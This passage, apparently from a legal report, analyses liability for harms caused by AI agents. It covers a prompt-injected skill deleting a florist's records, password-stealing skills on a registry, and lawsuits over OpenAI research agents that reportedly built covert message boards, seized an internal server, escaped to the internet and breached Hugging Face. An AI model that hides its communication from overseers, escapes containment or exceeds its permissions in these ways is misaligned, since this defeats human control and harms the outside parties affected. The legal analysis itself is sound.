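A negligence claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates. German law differs slightly because section 823 of the Civil Code protects a list of interests that includes property but not wealth in general. The florist therefore has to argue that losing a customer list is damage to property. German appeal courts, including one in Karlsruhe in 1995, have treated the deletion of data as damage to the disk that held it. This reasoning supports a claim if the list was on the florist's office computer, but the claim is weaker if it was on a cloud company's server, because the florist does not own that disk.

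The florist could sue any of these people, if it can find them:

| Defendant | Florist's argument | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Skill's author | Destroyed the records deliberately | No good reply, but nobody knows who the author is |
| Bookkeeper | Installed a stranger's code unread, let it delete files and used no sandbox | The skill had passed the registry's screening |
| OpenClaw Foundation | Left the sandbox off by default after months of reports about malicious skills | The software was free, carried warnings and let the user choose safer settings |
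| ClawHub's managers | Let a malicious skill through | They screened it and removed it when told |
| Model developer | Its model carried out a destructive instruction without asking | The instruction looked like part of the task, and the framework controls permissions |

The claim against the bookkeeper is the most straightforward, although nobody has yet established what a reasonable user of an agent does. Jenkins and colleagues offer a possible standard, arguing that oversight is effective only if the responsible person can intervene, understands the situation, has authority to act and has a procedure to follow. A bookkeeper who was asleep while the agent had permission to delete files could not intervene. A court can reduce the award, perhaps heavily, if the florist kept no backups.

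The case against the OpenClaw Foundation is harder to make. German commentators often compare free software to a gift, and a giver is normally liable only for intent or gross negligence. The florist could reply that the bookkeeper installed OpenClaw, so the florist never received the gift. But a court might hesitate to make a volunteer project more liable to strangers than to its own users. Platform law also limits what the florist can demand of ClawHub.

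#### Foreseeability and the hacker in the middle

Negligence law generally asks whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and a claimant does not have to show that anyone could have predicted the exact sequence of events. This weakens the argument, which defendants will probably make, that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, could not have known what it would write, but an attack on somebody is arguably a foreseeable result of giving a combative agent a blog and not reading its posts. Jack Luo, the student whose agent opened a dating profile, has a better defence, because the instruction was to explore and join sites for agents.

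A careless defendant can also escape liability when someone else's crime comes between the carelessness and the harm. Lawyers call such a crime an intervening cause, or a superseding cause if it ends the defendant's liability. Under American law, it usually does not end liability if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Installing unread code is careless mainly because the code may be malicious, so the bookkeeper could not rely on the code author's crime as a defense. The model developer has a better argument because its model did not choose the skill or set the permissions, and both a criminal and a careless operator came between the developer's work and the deletion.

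#### Evidence

The florist also needs records of what the agent did, but they are on the bookkeeper's laptop and the developer's servers. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts "need not always pierce the black box". If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone.

That inference is strongest when one party controlled the thing that went wrong. It would be fairly strong against the bookkeeper, who picked the software, the skill and the permissions, but much weaker against the model developer, because even a well-made model might have followed the hidden instruction.

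### The same facts in California

A florist in Sacramento could sue much the same defendants. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. The florist would instead have to show that a company had been negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks the threat of such claims can still push companies to improve their controls, as it has in computer security.

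The florist faces another obstacle because American negligence law generally gives no compensation for purely financial loss unless the parties have a special relationship. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that lost trade because of a gas leak near Los Angeles. American product liability law also mostly leaves a business's purely financial losses to contract law. The florist would need to argue that deleting data is damage to property, and courts have disagreed about similar points in insurance disputes. A federal court in Arizona interpreted physical damage to computers broadly in 2000, while a federal appeals court held in 2003 that data is not tangible property.

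California has one rule written for AI, Assembly Bill 316, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording covers model developers, programmers who adapt a framework, and operators.

But AB 316 doesn't create a duty of care or make anyone strictly liable. It expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The bookkeeper could still blame the skill's author, and the model developer could still blame the bookkeeper. AB 316 therefore adds little in the florist's case, where a human wrote the instruction to delete.

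California's bar on blaming an agent's autonomy should matter more when the agent chose the act. If MJ Rathbun's operator were sued there, the operator could not argue that the agent had written the post by itself. The operator could still argue that the harm was not foreseeable, using much of the same evidence. Judges will have to decide how much a defendant may say about an agent's independence when contesting foreseeability.

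Courts have decided few cases about agents that act through software tools, so lawyers have to argue from related cases. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put a third of the blame on Tesla for a crash in which a car on Autopilot killed one person and badly injured another as they stood beside a parked car. The jury put the rest on the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla's share, including punitive damages, came to about $243 million. The case shows that a user's obvious carelessness does not necessarily excuse the maker, though the harm was physical and it was clear whose car had caused it. Earlier that year, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed, treating its app as a product for some purposes.

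### The EU's new product liability rules

Under the European Union's product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful, so claimants do not have to prove carelessness. The Directive replaces one from 1985, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. It applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026 (a correction in May moved the date by one day), so the older rules still govern this year's OpenClaw and laboratory incidents.

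Software now counts as a product whether the user installs it or reaches it over the internet. Providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, according to the Directive's thirteenth recital, which Lexaris reproduces. So does a business that sells someone else's agent under its own brand, according to ActuIA. The recital also says that information and "mere source code" are not products. The exclusion of information could matter for skills, because a skill made up entirely of written instructions looks more like a recipe than a program, and it isn't clear how a court would classify it.

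#### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect, or than the law requires. A court must consider how people can be expected to use the product, which other products they can be expected to connect to it, and whether it can learn after its release. This test suits agents better than the AI Act's classification by intended purpose, because a maker cannot avoid liability by describing its product vaguely.

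The level of safety that people are entitled to expect of an agent is still unclear. If a model obeys a prompt injection, its developer may argue that the public cannot expect a model to resist every such attack, because none does. The claimant can reply that a product with a known weakness should not be able to delete files without asking. The developer could not easily use the Directive's defence for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product was released, because prompt injection is well known. Mackey sees a remaining gap where an agent that is not defective acts independently and causes harm.

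#### Help with proof

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The presumption based on safety requirements will be less useful for agents until the AI Act's high-risk duties begin to apply in December 2027. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes causation. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is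 likely. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions. The law firm Covington (2025) expects the new rules to bring more claims.

Two other provisions would have fit the florist's case. A manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party's act contributes to the damage, so the manufacturer could not lower its share by blaming the skill's author. It also cannot use a contract term to exclude its liability to the injured person.

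#### Why the florist cannot use them

The florist cannot claim because it is a company, and only natural persons can. Trading as an individual would not help, because the Directive covers the destruction of data only if the data are "not used for professional purposes". According to the recitals, even partly professional use rules out a claim. The Directive would not compensate the lost orders either, because it covers financial loss only when the loss results from injury or from covered damage to property or data.

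A claim by Hugging Face would fail for the same reasons, and OpenAI could add that it had never put its research model on the market. Shambaugh is a natural person, but the Directive does not cover damage to reputation unless it leads to a medically recognised psychological injury. According to ActuIA, the Directive also does not cover the loss when an agent empties somebody's bank account.

The florist can still bring claims in contract and negligence, because the Directive leaves those national rules alone. Lawmakers have traditionally reserved strict product liability for people who cannot easily insure themselves or bargain with a manufacturer. It makes sense to exclude a bank or an airline on that basis, but a three-person flower shop has about as little bargaining power with an American AI company as its customers do.

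#### Free software and a private victim

Suppose a retired teacher runs OpenClaw at home, and the same skill deletes twenty years of family photographs. The teacher is a natural person and the data are private, but it is difficult to find a manufacturer.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software when its development or supply is not part of a commercial activity. The recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, explain that this is to avoid hampering innovation and research. They add that supply by a non-profit is normally non-commercial, so the OpenClaw Foundation is probably exempt. However, IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024), from an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian consultant's guide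 for small businesses, also doubts that the exemption covers a free tool that a company offers on its business website.

The teacher could still sue the model's developer, which supplies the model commercially, but would have to show that the model itself was defective. The case would be easier if the teacher had bought a ready-made service based on OpenClaw, because the seller would then be the manufacturer and would be liable for defects in the free code it had built in.

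The seller's responsibility for the skill is less clear. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component that it added to the product, or that somebody else added with its consent. According to the recitals, making a connection technically possible is not consent. A company that approves each skill may therefore take on more liability than one that lets users install anything, which could discourage companies from reviewing skills. A court could correct for this by treating an agent that accepts any stranger's skill as defective in itself.

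Even if the teacher wins, the award may be small. The cost of recovering the files can be calculated, but compensation for the distress depends on national law.

### How many countries are ready

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to turn the Directive into national law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only three of the 27 had finished by late summer: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken only initial steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress.

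Germany has since become at least the fourth. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria began consulting on a draft in October but had no bill before parliament as of 4 December. In the summer, Reed Smith described Slovakia and the Netherlands as nearly as far along as Germany, so the number may be higher.

The delay matters because a victim generally cannot rely on an untransposed directive against a private company. A Spanish court would have to apply existing Spanish law and interpret it in line with the Directive as far as the Spanish wording allowed. The victim might also have a claim against the Spanish state for the delay.

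The national laws will differ slightly even when every state has one. Finland will deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, which could matter to developers of new kinds of AI. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make the presumptions for technically complex cases easier to trigger. Reed Smith doubts whether the Directive allows that wording.

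### The directive that was withdrawn

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims like the florist's. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Mackey reports that industry groups had argued the directive would overburden developers.

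The proposal would have kept the requirement of fault but made parts of it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and presumed a breach of duty if they refused. If a claimant showed a relevant fault and proved that the AI's output caused the damage, a court could have presumed that the fault led to the output. For systems that were not high-risk, this presumption would have applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the proposal would have allowed claims by companies as well as individuals, and for any loss that national law recognised.

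Politicians from several parties renewed the argument after the laboratory incidents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says members of the European Parliament have pointed to gaps that leave individuals and businesses without full protection when AI companies' experiments cause harm. In a debate in October, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, according to Stanciuc, though the Act gives the florist no claim for damages.

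The withdrawn proposal would have given the florist only limited help. Its disclosure rules would not have applied, because a bookkeeping agent is not high-risk. In a claim against the bookkeeper, the florist can already prove fairly easily that installing an unread skill caused the loss of the records. The main obstacle there is that the bookkeeper has little money. The presumption would have been more useful against the model developer, because it is very hard to show that a particular training decision led a model to delete a particular file. But the florist would first have had to prove that the developer was careless, which would have required access to the company's internal records.

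## Can computer-crime, nuisance and consumer law fill the gap?

Hugging Face would struggle to recover its losses from OpenAI under the rules on defective products, and an American negligence claim would face limits on recovering purely financial loss. But breaking into a company's servers is also a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking statute, which also lets victims sue. State attorneys general and consumer agencies can also act against dangerous or misleading business practices, even if no victim has come forward.

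By early December 2026, two lawsuits over the breach were before a court in San Francisco, and a federal agency was investigating. No court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke any law, so the plaintiffs' accounts were allegations except where OpenAI had confirmed them.

### The missing intention

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) observes that a person who knowingly exploited a flaw to get into another company's systems would plainly be committing a crime, but it thinks the question is harder when an agent does it. Each of the main offences in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) requires a mental state as well as an act.

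| Offence in section 1030 | What the person does | What they must know or intend |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Enters a computer without authorisation and obtains information | Intends the access |
| (a)(4) | Enters a computer to carry out a fraud and obtains something of value | Knows of the access and intends to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sends a program or command that damages a computer | Knowingly sends it and intends the damage |
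| (a)(5)(B) | Enters a computer and causes damage | Intends the access and is reckless about the damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Enters a computer and causes damage and financial loss | Intends the access; no mental state needed for the damage |

OpenAI's agents got into production systems, copied private code and took credentials, so most of the acts are easy to prove, but the mental state is not. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to hack targets inside a sealed test, and nobody has produced evidence that any employee wanted them to enter a real company. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a note for the law firm Ballard Spahr, points out that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. Some of the agents wrote that they were acting without permission, but prosecutors cannot charge a model, and no American court has treated a model's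 reasoning as its developer's intention.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, while "no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

The case of the Australian fitness class, whose booking system an agent allegedly hacked, shows how this could happen outside a laboratory. Suppose it had happened in California. In August the federal appeals court that covers the state held that when a shopper sends Perplexity's agent to Amazon's website, the shopper "accesses" the site and Perplexity does not, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On that reasoning, the user accessed the booking system but had no guilty intention, and the company that built the agent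 did not access it. The ruling was preliminary and concerned an agent doing what its users had asked, so a court might not extend it to an agent that broke in on its own initiative. It is also less useful to OpenAI, because its tests had no outside user to take responsibility.

British law has a similar gap, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the defendant to know that the access is unauthorised. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm.

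The CFAA works much better against the people who planted password-stealing skills on ClawHub. They intended both the access and the theft, and using somebody else's agent gives them no defence. The difficulty for their victims is identifying them.

### Is recklessness enough?

Some lawyers reply that the company's own state of mind can supply the missing element. Cohen and colleagues rely on section 1030(a)(5)(B), which mentions recklessness. They argue that OpenAI set a highly capable model to exploit software flaws while its safeguards were deliberately turned off and it had some route to the internet, and that this could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk.

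That plausibly describes what OpenAI did, but it doesn't quite match the offence. Recklessness applies only to the damage, and the prosecutor must still prove that the defendant intended the access. The provision fits a hacker who breaks in on purpose and crashes a server by accident, whereas OpenAI may have been careless about whether its agents would get into anyone's systems at all.

Cohen and colleagues also cite two court decisions. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers without further direction. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a federal court in Georgia allowed a claim against a carmaker whose remote software update had allegedly caused unintended damage. Under these decisions, lack of intent to cause damage is not a defence, and a program's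 access to a computer can count as an intrusion even after its author has stopped directing it. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche meant its update to reach the cars, whereas OpenAI was trying, though badly, to keep its agents contained.

Prosecutors may do better to argue knowledge than recklessness. American courts generally treat "wilful blindness" as equivalent to knowledge. The Supreme Court held in a 2011 patent case that a defendant is wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it, and that recklessness is not enough. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July after agents had reached the internet and taken over an internal server. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at the company thought another break-out highly likely and deliberately avoided checking. If the company's leaders did not understand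 what had happened, as OpenAI says, the restart was careless at most.

In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order may lead to more prosecutions, but a president cannot change the elements of an offence.

A civil claim by Hugging Face would meet the same obstacle, because the company would have to prove a violation, including the intention. Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue, and the cost of forensic work and rebuilt machines would easily pass the $5,000 threshold that usually applies. But the same section bars claims for the negligent design of software, and OpenAI would surely cite that bar.

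Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce a safeguard, who approved it and what containment they relied on. A company could use such a record to rebut an accusation of recklessness, but the record would also show a prosecutor what the company knew.

### A nonprofit sues under California's hacking law

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told *WIRED* that LASST sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

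LASST relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. It applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes [it] to be accessed". This wording helps LASST because a company that launches an agent can cause a computer to be accessed without accessing it directly. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used Hugging Face's data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for code such as a virus.

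Section 502 still requires knowledge. LASST argues that the agents acted "knowingly", and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports. The argument about employees is the stronger one, because it does not depend on attributing a mental state to software. LASST alleges these facts, among others:

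- OpenAI ran the tests without its usual filters against high-risk hacking.
- By 26 May agents had turned Artifactory, an internal software tool, into a covert message board and used a flaw in it to reach the internet.
- On 26 June they seized administrator control of it.
- After OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, agents quickly built a new message board.
- On 10 and 11 July agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset against Hugging Face. They went from running code in one worker process to controlling several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

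Much of this comes from OpenAI's own technical report and from METR's investigation, so OpenAI may not dispute many of the events, but it will dispute what its staff knew. Someone who knew on 7 July that agents had once reached the internet did not necessarily know that they would break into another company within days.

LASST also invokes AB 316, the California law that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. That should rule out the simplest defence, but it doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI had the knowledge section 502 requires.

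LASST may also not be entitled to sue. Only the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data can bring a civil claim directly under section 502. LASST therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and lets a plaintiff use a breach of another law as the unlawful practice. A private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the breach. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time countering an insurer's policy, provided the work was separate from the lawsuit. OpenAI could reply that giving briefings about AI accidents is LASST's normal work.

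LASST also calls OpenAI's conduct unfair because it makes outsiders bear the costs of the company's unsafe decisions. This claim could survive even if the court found that nobody at OpenAI knew about the intrusion.

LASST is seeking injunctions and legal fees, but not damages. One injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. An order limited to knowing access might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI says it discovered its role only afterwards. Whitmer told Axios that an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. OpenAI calls the breach a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

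### California's public nuisance claim

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC of public nuisance and of breaking the Unfair Competition Law.

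Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance is something that harms health or interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. It is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, and the courts require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. Judges have disagreed about how broadly the doctrine applies. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld an order that three companies pay to deal with lead paint they had promoted decades earlier. In 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected a nuisance claim against makers of opioid painkillers.

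Nuisance law has a clear advantage here because the state does not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The companies' knowledge of the hazard mattered in the lead paint case, which may be why Bonta stresses that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

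Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to having lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Without a definition of losing control, that number could include anything from a stray web request to the Hugging Face breach. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint lists earlier incidents at RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and a German site called DseWiki, and accuses agents of taking data from Australian government websites. Some agents allegedly reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. The other incidents matter to the nuisance claim because a break-in at one company might not affect enough people.

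OpenAI may contest some of the details. Bonta says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to the timeline OpenAI published in August, its staff linked the agents to the breach after an internal alert and then informed Hugging Face.

OpenAI can also argue that there is nothing left to abate, because it stopped using the research model in July. Bonta argues that the danger comes from how OpenAI secures and monitors its tests, and the company is still testing new models.

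The unfair competition claim is partly about OpenAI's public statements. Bonta alleges that the company assured people it used robust monitoring and secure test environments, while breaking its own internal policies and continuing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. Under the "fraudulent" part of the Unfair Competition Law, the state must show that the statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone lost money. A judge can compare a published promise with the company's internal records, which is much easier than deciding what an agent intended.

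Those records are in dispute. Bonta says OpenAI answered his office's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

The state wants an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, civil penalties and the surrender of profits. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, it also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost. That request probably won't help Hugging Face much, because restitution under the Unfair Competition Law normally means returning money the defendant obtained from someone, and OpenAI did not receive what Hugging Face spent on repairs.

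OpenAI responded that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. Other plaintiffs have already sued its competitors. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed days earlier with Public Citizen and two other organisations, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Similar accidents at other companies don't excuse OpenAI, though they might help it argue that its precautions were normal for the industry.

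### What counts as one violation?

Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the most the Unfair Competition Law normally allows. The law does not define a violation, so judges look for a way of counting violations that reasonably fits the conduct. The total depends almost entirely on which one they choose.

In Illustration 1, a court counts each of 80 losses of control as one violation. The maximum penalty is then 80 × $2,500, or $200,000, for each defendant and $400,000 for the two combined.

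For Illustration 2, suppose a court finds that one million Californians (an invented figure) saw a misleading statement about OpenAI's safeguards, and counts each of them. The maximum is then $2.5 billion for each defendant and $5 billion for both.

OpenAI could easily pay the smaller amount. The larger one is possible because California courts have counted individual communications as separate violations before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, based on hundreds of thousands of violations at $1,250 each. Judges can set a lower rate, though, and must avoid penalties grossly out of proportion to the wrong. The state may therefore recover far more on its claim about OpenAI's public statements than on its claim about the agents' actions.

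### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), the inquiry began in the summer and concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, but early reports did not say what conduct the FTC was examining. In mid-October, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

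The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices, and the agency does not have to prove intent for either. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point that would affect their choices. A practice is unfair only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
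- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The people whose data was on Hugging Face could hardly have avoided OpenAI's agents, so the second condition is the easiest to meet. The FTC has treated poor security as an unfair practice before, and in 2015 an appeals court upheld its authority to do so in a case against the hotel company Wyndham, after hackers had stolen guests' payment details. But those guests were Wyndham's own customers, whereas many of Hugging Face's users may never have dealt with OpenAI. The FTC would also have to show that the injury was substantial. OpenAI would probably argue that everyone benefits when a company learns how well a model can hack before releasing it. That benefit is a good reason to test such models, but it hardly justifies weak containment during the tests.

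The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind. It usually obtains an order, often by agreement, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. The order also has to be specific. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to maintain "reasonable" data security, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order requiring OpenAI to contain its agents properly could fail for the same reason.

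Scott Shambaugh would get little help from the FTC or California's consumer law, because the operator of the agent that attacked him was apparently not running a business and had made no promises to the public.

### The White House prefers lawsuits

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules.

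The administration has added voluntary commitments. On 29 September technology leaders signed an accord at the White House. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes it as self-regulatory. The FTC confirmed its investigation the next day. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

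On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and fix any harm. It said it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". A statement from a White House task force does not create a legal duty to report, though it may well be effective with companies that need the government's goodwill.

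Bessent's position assumes that injured people can sue and win. Hugging Face, the company that was hacked, had not sued by the end of September, and a nonprofit and a state government took up the matter instead. Neither can easily get Hugging Face its money back. Congress is considering bills that would change who is liable, but until one passes, the threat of lawsuits depends on statutes whose mental-state requirements fit human hackers.

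The accord could still have some legal effect. If a company publicly promises outside audits and then doesn't carry them out, it may have deceived the public, and the FTC or a state attorney general could act on that even though the promise was voluntary. The risk is that companies will make vaguer promises, especially now that California is suing OpenAI partly over its past assurances about safety.

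## What must the platforms that agents use and come from do?

The lawsuits against OpenAI may take years, and they are possible only because the plaintiffs can identify the defendant. A platform can delete a skill, hide a post or close an account within hours, without knowing who is behind it. ClawHub, GitHub and Hugging Face can remove the agents, models and skills they distribute. Moltbook and ordinary social networks can remove what agents write, and shops and banks can block agents' purchases and payments. Model developers, who sell access to their models by the call, can stop an agent altogether by closing its operator's account.

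The law is most detailed for platforms that store other people's material.

### How the EU treats hosting services

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, a hosting service is not liable for illegal material stored by a user if the service doesn't know about it or removes it promptly after finding out. Article 8 prevents governments from making a host monitor everything it stores. Article 7 lets a host search for illegal material voluntarily without losing its protection. ClawHub's screening is therefore safer under the DSA than under product liability law, where approving a skill might make a seller responsible for it.

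A host usually learns of illegal material through a notice. Article 16 requires every hosting service, whatever its size, to let anyone report such material electronically. The person reporting it should explain why it is illegal, give its exact location and identify themselves. The notice counts as knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A host that then does nothing can be liable under whichever national law the material breaks. If the host removes the material, Article 17 requires it to tell the uploader why.

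Further duties depend on the type and size of the service:

| Duty | Who owes it | Are small firms exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Act on notices and explain removals | Every hosting service | No |
| Offer appeals, and suspend people who often upload illegal material | Online platforms, meaning hosts that also publish what they store | Yes |
| Collect traders' names, addresses and identity documents, and warn buyers about illegal products | Platforms where consumers buy from traders | Yes |
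| Assess and reduce risks to society | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | No |

A small firm has fewer than 50 staff, and yearly sales or assets of no more than €10 million. GitHub cannot claim the exemption because it belongs to Microsoft. Moltbook probably could when its database was open to the world in January, but Meta bought it in March. (Article 19 lets a platform keep the exemption for a year after outgrowing it.)

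### A password-stealing skill on ClawHub

In 2026, several skills on ClawHub sent users' passwords to outside servers. ClawHub stores and publishes strangers' work, so it is an online platform in the ordinary sense. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers only services "normally provided for remuneration", and ClawHub is free. But the European Commission has applied the DSA to Wikipedia, so being free probably doesn't exempt a non-profit registry. ClawHub would also need a substantial connection to the EU, such as a significant number of users there.

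EU law requires member states to criminalise the distribution of tools made for breaking into computers, so the skill is illegal content. If the researcher's notice quotes the lines of code that send the passwords, ClawHub has little to examine and must act promptly.

By February, after the first malicious skills came to light, Steinberger had added a reporting button to ClawHub, and the registry automatically hid any skill that more than three users had reported. This is faster than waiting for someone to assess a legal notice, but four accounts acting together could presumably hide a legitimate skill too.

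The notice system works less well for the skill that steered users towards financial products for a hidden commission. Undisclosed advertising can break EU consumer law, but ClawHub would have to work out whether the author was a trader and whether the agent's recommendations were advertising. A notice might therefore not be enough for ClawHub to be treated in law as knowing that the skill was illegal.

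ClawHub also does not lose its protection just because its managers knew from February that criminals were using the registry. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, in cases about YouTube and a file-sharing service, that a host loses protection only if it knows about specific illegal material. Somebody therefore has to find and report each illegal skill, and its author can then upload another under a different name.

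The DSA's rules on tracing traders were meant to make that harder, but they don't apply here because the skills are free, their authors don't present themselves as traders, and ClawHub is probably small enough to be exempt anyway. In early 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill.

Removing a skill from the registry also leaves it on the machines of people who installed it. The DSA requires a large marketplace that learns a trader has sold an illegal product to warn consumers who bought it in the previous six months, but it doesn't impose this duty on ClawHub. This seems to me the most serious gap for skills, because users who don't know a skill was malicious won't replace the passwords it stole.

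In *Web 4.0 and the Accountability Vacuum*, an American Enterprise Institute article, Tews and Kolpakov (2026) report over 1,100 malicious skills and about 14,000 downloads, though a download does not prove a theft. They want marketplaces for agents' add-ons to disclose malicious packages, submit to audits, join coordinated takedowns and face liability if they fail to act. The DSA already provides for liability after notice, but it does not require small registries to disclose malicious packages or submit to audits. The exemption for small firms is reasonable for a hobbyist's forum, but a registry with a handful of staff can distribute tens of thousands of skills to programs that hold people's passwords.

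### A defamatory post by an unidentified agent

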